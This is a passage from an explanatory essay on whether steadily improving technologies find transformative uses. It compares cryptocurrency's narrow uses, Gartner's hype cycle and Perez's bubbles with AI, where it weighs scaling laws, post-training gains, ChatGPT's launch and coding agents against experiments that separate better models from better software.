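| Bitcoin, 2009 | up to 7 | almost nothing | about an hour |
| Bitcoin, 2025 | about 5 | about $1 | about an hour |
| Ethereum, 2025 | 15 to 20 | often under $1 | about 13 minutes |
| Solana, 2025 | about 1,000 | about a cent or less | about 13 seconds |

Going from 7 transactions a second to 1,000 in sixteen years takes about seven doublings, or one about every 27 months. That is close to the rate Moore gave for chips in 1975. Ethereum also gained capacity from "layer 2" networks, which process transactions elsewhere and record a summary on Ethereum, usually for a few cents or less. But some of this progress made it harder for people to check the ledger for themselves, which was the original point of cryptocurrency. Solana, for example, needs powerful, expensive computers, so fewer people can do it. The card company Visa, which doesn't have this aim, averages about 8,000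 transactions a second.

The launch of Bitcoin Cash was close to an experiment on whether more capacity brings new uses. In August 2017, some Bitcoin users who wanted cheaper payments split off and started Bitcoin Cash, with blocks eight times as large as Bitcoin's and later 32 times as large. It shared Bitcoin's transaction history up to the split and ran nearly the same software, but its fees were far lower. Shoppers did not switch to it, and for most of the following years it carried a small fraction of Bitcoin's traffic. The comparison is imperfect because Bitcoin kept the name and most of the users, but it shows that high fees were not the only thing keeping people from paying with bitcoins.

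### What people used them for

Speculation has been the main use of cryptocurrency from early on. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, 2021) traced who was on each side of Bitcoin's transactions. About 90% of the recorded volume had no economic meaning, because it was things like change returning to the sender or people moving coins between their own addresses. Of the rest, 75 to 80% since 2015 involved exchanges and similar trading businesses.

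Household surveys show the same pattern. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2021, a boom year, 12% of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency. While 11% had held it as an investment, only 2% had bought something with it and 1% had sent it to friends or family.

Most of the small investors did badly. Raphael Auer and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements collected data on trading app downloads in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. They found that new users arrived after the price of Bitcoin had risen, and estimated that about three-quarters of these users had probably lost money on it, assuming they bought when they first downloaded an app.

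Illegal trade was the first use of Bitcoin that other payment systems would not allow. Silk Road, an online market for drugs, opened in 2011 and took only bitcoins until the FBI closed it in 2013. Estimates of the amount of illegal trade differ widely. In *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (2019), Sean Foley, Jonathan Karlsen and Tālis Putniņš linked 46% of Bitcoin transactions up to April 2017 to illegal activity, whereas Makarov and Schoar put illegal trade, scams and gambling together at under 3% of volume. Part of the gap arises because the first study counted transactions and ended before the boom of late 2017, while the second measured value and included years in which trading was far larger. Both results are consistent with illegal trade mattering a lot in Bitcoin's early years and speculation later becoming much larger.

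Ethereum's programs made new uses possible, and three of these led to booms. In 2017 and 2018, start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling tokens, often with little more than a document describing what they would build. In *Digital Tulips?*, Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky used Twitter activity to judge whether these start-ups had survived, and found that only about 44% were still active four months after their sale.

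Lending followed in 2020. A BIS bulletin by Sirio Aramonte and colleagues (2022) explains why it stayed within crypto. Borrowers are anonymous, so the lending programs require collateral worth more than the loan. Someone might have to deposit $150 in one cryptocurrency to borrow $100 in another. Such a loan doesn't help a family that needs a mortgage, but it suits a trader who wants to bet more without selling what he has. The bulletin concludes that the loans mostly financed speculation in cryptocurrencies.

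Collectibles came next. These are tokens that record ownership of a digital picture or other item. In March 2021 a buyer paid $2.9 million for one that represented the first message posted on Twitter. When he tried to auction it about a year later, the highest bid by the deadline was around $280. His case was extreme, but the market as a whole also fell steeply in 2022.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar, usually by holding dollars or US government debt of equal value. The largest, Tether, dates from 2014. Stablecoins in circulation grew from about $5 billion at the end of 2019 to about $300 billion in late 2025. They are the strongest evidence that cryptocurrency found a serious use. Brad DeLong remarked that nobody sees a serious use for Bitcoin beyond storing value and betting on the price, and stablecoins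 count against that remark if it is extended to all cryptocurrency.

Judging how seriously stablecoins are used requires separating payments from trading. Suppose a trader sends $1,000 in stablecoins to an exchange, the exchange moves it to another of its own accounts, and the trader withdraws it the next day. The blockchain records $3,000 of transfers, but nobody has bought anything. The totals that promoters compare with Visa's, in the tens of trillions of dollars a year, include many such transfers.

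The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* of November 2025 reported that about 80% of trades on the main type of crypto exchange involved stablecoins. Only about 0.5% of stablecoin volume appeared to be genuine transfers under $250, the size an ordinary person makes. That measure excludes payments between businesses, which are larger. The consultancy McKinsey and the data firm Artemis tried to count every kind of real payment and estimated about $390 billion for 2025, out of some $35 trillion in raw volume. Even this industry estimate puts payments at only about 1% of the total.

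A small share of an enormous total can still matter to the people who depend on it. *DeFiying gravity?* (2025), by Raphael Auer, Ulf Lewrick and Jan Paulick of the BIS, examined crypto flows among 184 countries between 2017 and 2024. Flows of stablecoins and small Bitcoin transfers were larger between countries where sending money by the usual means was expensive. An International Monetary Fund paper by Marco Reuter (2025) found that stablecoin flows were largest, relative to GDP, in Latin America and in Africa and the Middle East. A shopkeeper in a country with 50% inflation may have good reason to want digital dollars that the local bank cannot or will not provide. Criminals also used stablecoins, which made up 63% of illicit crypto transactions by value in 2024, according to the tracing firm Chainalysis.

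Technical improvement helped here. In 2021 the average Ethereum fee was often above $20, which would have taken a tenth of a $200 remittance. Many people moved their stablecoins to Tron, a cheaper network, and later to networks with fees of a few cents. Someone in 2014 who knew only that fees would fall could have guessed that small international transfers would become practical. But falling fees did not create the other half of the product, a company that holds the dollars and pays them out on request. That is ordinary banking, and it depends on the kind of trusted institution that Bitcoin was supposed to replace.

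### The claim that applications come first

In 2018 many people in the business said that crypto was in an "infrastructure phase" and that applications would follow once the tools were good enough. Dani Grant and Nick Grossman disputed this in "The Myth of the Infrastructure Phase", an essay for USV. They had noticed that founders who built tools kept complaining that they could not get developers to build anything with them, which would be odd if developers were only waiting for tools.

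They proposed the opposite order. Somebody builds a breakout application with the tools already available. Its success shows which tools are missing, people build them, and the new tools make the next applications possible. The light bulb came in 1879, before the electric grid, which began in 1882. The aeroplane flew in 1903, before airlines in 1919 and air traffic control in 1930. On the internet, messaging and email came at the start of the 1970s, before Ethernet and the internet's basic protocols in 1973.

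The internet example fails at its first step, because email between computers needed the ARPANET, which had opened in 1969. The lamp example is nearly as weak. Edison worked on the lamp and its power system together, and he chose a high-resistance filament partly so he could use thinner, cheaper copper wires in the streets. Some of the later dates don't fit either. USV lists two companies from 2014 as examples of companies that built video tools in response to popular video apps, but one of the apps it lists, Instagram Stories, only came out in 2016.

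It is hard to say which came first partly because "infrastructure" has no natural beginning. The aeroplane came before the airport but after the petrol engine, so a historian can put either applications or infrastructure first by choosing where to start. The distinction does not work for Bitcoin, because the coin and the network that carries it appeared on the same day. In an update a few days later, USV agreed with readers that crypto networks make the distinction less clear, since anybody can build on top of any application.

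The essay also concedes a lot to the other side, acknowledging that few people bought light bulbs until there was a grid and that YouTube had to wait for broadband. Fred Wilson, a founder of USV, put the point about YouTube more strongly on a podcast a week or so earlier (Wilson and Dixon, 2018, *Technological Trends, Financial Capital, and the Dynamics of Disruption*). He attributed 80 to 90% of its success to broadband, and most of the rest to people being able to put its videos on their own pages and send each other links. He knew an entrepreneur who had built much the same thing in about 1999, when it "didn't make any sense".

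The warning against building too far ahead is still sensible, because a company that makes tools for applications nobody has written has to guess what those applications will need. Grant and Grossman expected crypto infrastructure to be hard to build until a new breakout application showed what to build, and they were waiting for one.

If having many users is enough to count, several such applications arrived. Trading and lending programs took off in 2020, collectibles in 2021, and during the 2024 US presidential election people bet more than $3 billion on the result through Polymarket, a crypto betting market. Some applications led to new infrastructure, as the essay predicted. CryptoKitties, a game about breeding cartoon cats, clogged Ethereum in late 2017, and its makers then built their own blockchain that could handle more players. The crowded networks of 2021 also gave people a strong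 reason to move to layer 2.

People still complained about a lack of applications after new ones appeared. In Blockworks' *Does Web3 infrastructure even matter if there are no apps?*, an undated report on a later podcast, one host says, "Everyone's building infrastructure. No apps." Vance Spencer, an investor, asks in reply whether stablecoins count as an app. His partner Michael Anderson adds that infrastructure companies could still raise money while application companies struggled, because investors wanted application companies to show that people used their product. If he is right, the industry built so much infrastructure partly because infrastructure companies could go longer without showing that.

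The answer to Spencer's question should be yes. USV's history of crypto leaves out Tether, which was already four years old when USV published it. Two specialists listed the field's applications and missed the one that would matter most, much as the ARPANET's planners thought of email but did not expect it to matter so much. This supports step 2, that the trend does not reveal the uses, more than it supports the claim that applications come first.

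### Why the uses stayed narrow

The simplest explanation is that most people already had a better way to pay. Brazil's central bank launched Pix, a phone payment system, in November 2020. It is free for individuals, works within seconds at any hour, and carried more than 60 billion payments in 2024. A blockchain offers a ledger that no single institution controls, but Brazilians splitting a restaurant bill trusted the central bank enough not to need one.

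El Salvador tried hard to create demand for Bitcoin. In September 2021 it made Bitcoin legal tender, required businesses to accept it, and gave $30 in bitcoins to every citizen who installed a government payment app. *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?* (Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten, 2023) reports a face-to-face survey of 1,800 households. Most people who installed the app stopped using it once they had spent the $30, and everyday payments in Bitcoin remained rare. In early 2025 the government dropped the requirement that businesses accept Bitcoin.

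Regulation is only part of the explanation, though supporters of crypto often blame it. China banned crypto trading in 2021, and American banks were wary of stablecoins until Congress passed a law on them in July 2025. But hostile regulation cannot explain the outcome in El Salvador, where the state was paying people to join. Weak regulation also gave crypto some of its uses. Start-ups sold tokens partly because selling shares to the public would have meant audited accounts and legal liability.

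Poor usability is a more plausible explanation. A person who loses the secret key to a Bitcoin account loses the money, and nobody can reverse a payment to the wrong address. El Salvador's app also had faults, so the experiment there doesn't rule this explanation out. But trading companies built simple apps that managed the keys for users, and tens of millions of people who wanted to speculate put up with the inconvenience and used them.

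Engineers may also have improved the wrong thing. A blockchain can prove that a token moved from one account to another, but it can't prove that a container arrived or that the coffee inside it is organic. Nor can it make companies cooperate. In 2018, the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a blockchain for shipping documents. They announced its closure in 2022, saying they had not secured the industry-wide cooperation it needed. Rival shipping lines had to agree to share data through a system that Maersk partly owned, and faster transactions would not have made them more willing to do so.

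The first explanation fits the pattern best. Outside speculation, crypto has found users where ordinary financial systems were expensive, unreliable or closed to them, such as people sending remittances, living with high inflation or dealing drugs. The second-best explanation, that engineers improved the wrong thing, is hard to separate from the first because they can't easily tell which improvement matters when they don't know who needs the product.

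### Gartner's hype cycle

People who still expect crypto to find big uses often say that every technology goes through a slump. They usually mean the *hype cycle*, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, drew in 1995. Gartner's cycle begins with an "innovation trigger", when a possible breakthrough attracts publicity even though there may be no usable product yet. Expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, and then rise slowly along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream use takes off.

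*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) describes the hype cycle graph as the sum of two curves, a bell-shaped curve for early excitement and an S-shaped one for the technology's maturity. With invented numbers, a technology might have 80 points of excitement and 5 of maturity in its second year, 10 and 20 in its fifth, and 0 and 70 in its tenth. The total falls from 85 to 30, then rises to 70. If the technology never matures, the total falls from 80 to 10 to 0. In the second year, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. The recovery depends entirely on the maturity curve, so investors can't predict it from the excitement.

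Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, present the graph as a way to "separate hype from reality" and to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner's analysts place each technology on it by judgement. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they look at stock-market activity, media mentions and questions from clients, and a cycle can last anywhere from 10 to 30 years. Because that range is so wide, hardly any disappointment can count as evidence against the theory. Bitcoin is less than 18 years old, so its believers could wait until 2039 before concluding that it had failed to follow the cycle.

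David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, thinks the hype cycle graph appeals to advocates of failed technologies because it makes success look inevitable. He traces the idea to a short magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted that he had not measured anything. But in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, one of the company's analysts says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out.

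Researchers have tested the hype cycle graph several times, with mostly poor results. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal, they also compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to support it with a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, went back to Gartner's own databases and again found inconsistencies. The two papers share an author and draw on the same 46 technologies, so they are not independent tests.

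In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), reprinted by Machine Learning Times, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly graphs of emerging technologies since 2000. The graphs contained more than 200 different entries, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and moved through the phases more or less in order. Gartner also spotted many of the period's most important technologies late or not at all.

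The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), extended Mullany's work and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to disappointment to wide use, while six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not rise again. If we count every recovery as a completed cycle, these figures imply that out of 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. The other 50 never enter it, and some of them, such as social media, spread widely.

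The article doesn't report how many technologies it covered, and its data are Gartner's fallible judgements. A technology that fell into the trough only two years before the count had little time to climb out, which would make the failure rate look too high. But even if the true rate were four in ten instead of six in ten, a slump would still be a poor reason to expect a recovery.

One study seems to contradict this. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), an analysis of 151 technologies showed that most pass through all five stages. That analysis, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen's *Picking the ICT technology winners*, calculated rankings and trends from Gartner's graphs for 2008 to 2017. Ten years is too short for most technologies to complete a cycle that takes 10 to 30, and Gartner's own placements cannot confirm its theory. Mullany used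 the same kind of placements, but found that technologies keep disappearing from the graphs, which is evidence against the theory even if Gartner's placements are accepted.

Crypto fits the graph badly in another way. Bitcoin's price fell by more than three-quarters after each of its peaks in 2013, 2017 and 2021, and each time it later reached a new high. Judged by excitement, crypto went through three full cycles, but apart from stablecoins, people still mostly traded it, as they had before.

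### Generative AI in the trough

Gartner put generative AI at the top of its hype cycle in 2023. By mid-2024 it had started to slide, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024), and a year later BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the trough. According to the Economist's figures, technologies in the trough fail more often than they recover.

Applying that rate to AI would be a mistake. The placement reflects how people in business felt, and their reasons largely concerned their own organisations. BigDATAwire cites Gartner's finding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI, and says that many teams lacked the skills or rules to manage it. These are delays in co-invention, and they don't show whether the invention will be worthwhile once organisations have done that work.

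The products covered by a name on Gartner's graph also keep changing. In 2023 Gartner put cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI over the internet, on the slope of enlightenment. In 2024 it moved them back to the bottom of the trough. THE Journal quotes Gartner's explanation that many new services based on generative AI had come to market and that users had trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. "Generative AI" has also covered very different models from one year to the next, so disappointment with the models of 2024 is weak evidence about those of 2026.

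By October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that companies worried less about what the models could do than about whether applications were reliable and worth the money. 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. These figures are more informative than a position on the hype cycle curve because a later survey can show whether they were right.

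### Bubbles that leave something behind

The economist Carlota Perez offers a more substantial reason to expect a recovery. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, which began with mechanised cotton, steam railways, steel and electricity, the mass-produced car, and the microprocessor. In the first two or three decades of each, financiers invest far more in the new technology than it can earn at the time, and a crash follows. By then, the money has built canals, tracks or cables. Once governments and businesses adapt their rules and habits, companies use this infrastructure, and the benefits spread for another two or three decades.

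In the standard example, the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors lost heavily but Britain kept the track. Something similar happened with the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies overbuilt in the 1990s. Unlike Gartner's graph, this account includes a mechanism. The crash wipes out the owners' profits but leaves the tracks or cables in place, and a new owner who buys them cheaply can charge less.

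Perez's argument, however, has the same weakness as Rosenberg's anecdotes. She picked five technologies that had already changed the world and looked back at their bubbles, so we can't learn from her cases how many bubbles leave nothing useful. She later distinguished bubbles around a major technology from those that come merely from easy credit, but people in a bubble may not be able to tell which kind it is.

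Perez's account is popular with crypto investors. Wilson says in the podcast with Dixon that his firm's partners are "really big fans" of hers, and he argues that the internet revolution has most of a century left to run, which is longer than her timetable. Dixon suggests that software may differ from her earlier cases. The car's basic design hardly changed after the 1930s, and innovation shifted to highways, shopping centres and trucking. Software can keep changing at its core while people build around it. If so, Perez's sequence, in which people build during a bubble and use what they built in the calm period that follows, may not hold for software.

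By Perez's test, the crypto boom left less behind than the railways did. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only Bitcoin's calculations, so the chips are of no use to anyone else. Some of the other infrastructure proved valuable for AI rather than payments, though almost none of the people who paid for it had AI in mind. CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining Ethereum on graphics chips and became one of the large companies that rent such chips to AI developers. In 2024 it agreed to lease sites from Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner with large electricity connections.

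AI spending could end the same way. Gartner (2026) calculates that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment, including financing, and earn a 12% return. It warns that they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion by the end of 2030 if they keep spending at the current pace. Like the railway crash, a write-down would hurt investors without making the technology useless. But a railway embankment lasts a century, while companies typically expect an AI server to last five or six years. The buildings and power lines would outlast a crash, but most of the chips would be old before new uses had much time to appear.

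### How much one case can prove

Step 3 says only that a technology can improve and attract money for years without finding transformative uses. One example is enough to support that, and crypto comes close to being one. After almost eighteen years it has a large following, one serious use in stablecoins, and no visible effect on how most people live or work. This refutes the claim that improvement always brings transformation within a couple of decades. It doesn't show that transformative uses will never come, since people could reasonably have said the same about electric motors in 1900.

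The example of cryptocurrency also doesn't show how often heavily funded, improving technologies fail to become transformative. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that 90% of them succeed or that only 50% do. If we pick one at random and it fails, our confidence in the 90% figure should drop from 50% to about 17%, because failure is five times as likely under the 50% figure. But critics chose crypto because it had disappointed. If they had 20 technologies to choose from, they would find at least one failure 88% of the time even if the 90% figure were correct, so our confidence in it should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

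Mullany's list of more than 200 technologies is better evidence on this point than crypto, because Gartner drew up the list before anyone knew how the technologies would turn out. But most entries were much narrower than AI or the internet, and few attracted anywhere near as much money.

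## What better models and new products have each contributed to AI's effects

According to step 4, AI is one more technology that improves along a trend but has large effects only once somebody finds uses for it. We can already check part of this, because AI's best-known products are recent and in some cases we know fairly well whether a better model or a new product came first.

### What a scaling law predicts

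Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. They split an enormous collection of documents into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the token that came next a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

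A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as developers build larger models and train them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have after training on infinite text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the other constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

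Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so ten times the computing power allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. This lowers the loss to 1.86 and raises the typical probability of the right token from about 14.4% to 15.5%.

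*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the same formula and got different constants. With these, ten times the computing power lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a gain about a quarter smaller than the original constants give. Both sets of constants produce a smooth curve that a laboratory can use to plan a training run.

The 0.07 fall in loss from ten times the computing power doesn't show what the new model will be good for, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains one number that the reader can get only by solving a problem. A model that goes from giving that number a 1% chance to a 90% chance has learned to solve the problem, but this lowers its average loss on the document by only 0.0045, about a sixteenth of 0.07.

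Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used existing data to examine whether a model's loss predicts its performance on particular tasks. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss does correspond to ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. But laboratories change their data all the time.

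In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that loss is the best thing to watch because most other AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He may be right about where the intelligence comes from, but a forecaster needs to know what people will be able to do with it. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Moore, by comparison, could at least guess in 1965 that more components on a chip would lead to home computers.

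### Improvement without a lower loss

After pretraining, a model goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure this second stage.

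A table in 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and expected GPT-4o and o1 to be equally good. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), they scored 130, 133 and 140.

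In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Progress in pretraining then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scores on tests of ability did not accelerate nearly as much. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so part of the faster fall could be an artefact, but it would be surprising if all of it were.

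Models have improved through better methods as well as more computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much the methods contributed. They used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then measured the effect of computing power alone by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family's models differ in size but were trained in the same way. Multiplying computing power by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 points on their scale. Among leading models, ability at a fixed amount of computing power rose by 0.297 points a year. The computing power needed for a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

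Leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, so on these figures better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement. To account for the rest, computing power would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. But the estimated factor of six is very uncertain. It is 5 for the oldest Llama family, 4 for the second and 20 for the newest, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

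Kaplan likewise says that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in ability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need a lot of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

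It may not be possible to cleanly separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in method help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Most of that benefit would be lost without the extra computing power. We met the same problem in dividing the credit between better chips and new uses.

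AI has improved along measurable trends, but not very steadily. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, and that extending the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

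The bigger difference from chips is that AI laboratories aim some of their improvements at particular uses. Intel could double the number of transistors on a chip without knowing who would want them, but a laboratory that does reinforcement learning has to choose which tasks the model practises. Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this practice, according to 机器之心. If many of them consist of programming tasks, improving the model is to some extent the same as improving a programming tool. The idea that the underlying technology improves on its own and uses follow later therefore fits pretraining much better than the later stages of training.

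### ChatGPT and the models that came before it

ChatGPT is the best example of a new product built on technology that was already available. OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, counted more than 300 applications using it by March 2021, and dropped the waiting list that November. One start-up, Jasper, built a large business selling a program that used GPT-3 to write advertising copy, but most people had still never heard of the model.

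On November 30, 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a model that had finished training early that year. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. The new part was a free web page where anyone could talk to the model. A million people signed up in five days.

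OpenAI reported that 100 million people used ChatGPT each week in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Each doubling took six to nine months, in a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. The models did improve, as the table above shows, but a forecaster who relied on the scaling law would not have predicted an eightfold rise in use.

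The case for the product is weaker because OpenAI had also changed how it trained its models since 2020. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it might respond to a question with a list of further questions. OpenAI then used human ratings to train its models to follow instructions. In a paper from early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way on conversations. Some would count this training as an improvement to the model, and others as product design.

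A free chatbot was not enough by itself to attract a large audience. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3 free on the web in the United States. Its largest version had as many parameters as GPT-3, but it often said odd or false things and never became popular. It is roughly the comparison we want, because it was much the same product as ChatGPT, released a few months earlier with a model that was worse at conversation.

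On balance, ChatGPT supports the claim that uses set the timing, but only over a short period. A suitable model existed for at most a year before somebody gave it a good web interface. That is about as long as the gap between the Apple II having enough memory and a disk drive and the arrival of VisiCalc. A year hardly matters for a forecast about the 2020s. The response also surprised OpenAI's staff, which fits the pattern of people closest to a technology misjudging which of its uses will matter.

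### Coding agents and the models that made them work

A *coding agent* is a program that lets a language model do a programming job by reading files, writing code, running tests and trying again until the job is finished. People had this idea well before it worked. In March 2023 a developer released AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 pursue a goal in a loop. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it tended to repeat the same steps without making progress. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as an AI software engineer, but it completed three of the 20 tasks that the research group Answer.AI gave it.

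The models then improved quickly. One common test, SWE-bench Verified, measures the share of real bugs in published software that a system can fix, as checked by running the software's tests. By Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% in June 2024, an updated version fixed 49% in October, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 62% in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81% in November 2025.

Revenue from AI coding tools then grew quickly. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone in May. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $500 million by September, $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models, had been on sale since 2023 but didn't reach $100 million of annualised revenue until January 2025. It then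 reached $500 million by June and $1 billion by November.

The demand for an AI programmer was obvious long before the technology was ready. Similarly, geophysicists exploring for oil had their method before computing was cheap enough to use it. A forecaster who followed test scores could have made a reasonable guess at when AI programmers would arrive. One who followed loss would have missed this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on the same day as Claude Code, had a loss no lower than that of the model from June 2024.

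Good scores did not immediately make programmers faster. In early 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do the tasks best suited to AI without it. The tools had also improved and the developers had more practice, so the change does not isolate the effect of better models.

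### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments can separate the effects of model improvements from those of new products better than history can, because researchers can change either the model or the software around it while keeping the other fixed.

In 2024, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on 300 software faults from SWE-bench. It fixed 2.7% of them when the software only searched for relevant files and asked the model for a correction. It fixed 11% when it could type commands into a computer and see the results, and 18% when it had commands designed for a language model, such as a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time. Also in 2024, Tal Ridnik and colleagues at CodiumAI tested GPT-4 on programming-contest problems. Its success rate rose from 19% to 44% when their software made it reason about each problem, write its own tests and revise its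 answer.

The Princeton group later wrote a deliberately simple agent of about 100 lines and ran many models with it.

| What researchers changed | What stayed the same | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, from file search to purpose-built commands | GPT-4 Turbo | 300 from SWE-bench | 2.7% to 18% |
| Software, from one prompt to several steps | GPT-4 | Contest problems | 19% to 44% |
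| Model, from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | A 100-line agent | SWE-bench Verified | 22% to 74% |

A rise from 3% is hard to compare with a rise from 22%, so we compare the odds, the number of successes for each failure. Better software multiplied the odds by about eight in the first experiment, and a year of better models multiplied them by about ten and a half in the last. The two effects are close in size, which is more interesting than which one is larger, because the experiments used different sets of tasks.

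Most of the gain in the first experiment came from letting the model act and see the results, which is easy to program once somebody has thought of it. More elaborate software seems to have become less important. Opus 4.5 scored 74% with the 100-line agent and 81% in Anthropic's own tests. A company that had spent two years building elaborate tools around GPT-4 would have found that much of that work no longer mattered.

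None of these experiments measures how much improvements in models and software reinforce each other. To measure this, researchers would have to test an old and a new model, each with old and new software, and see whether changing both produces a larger gain than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. This would be a smaller and much cheaper version of the test that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed for whole economies.

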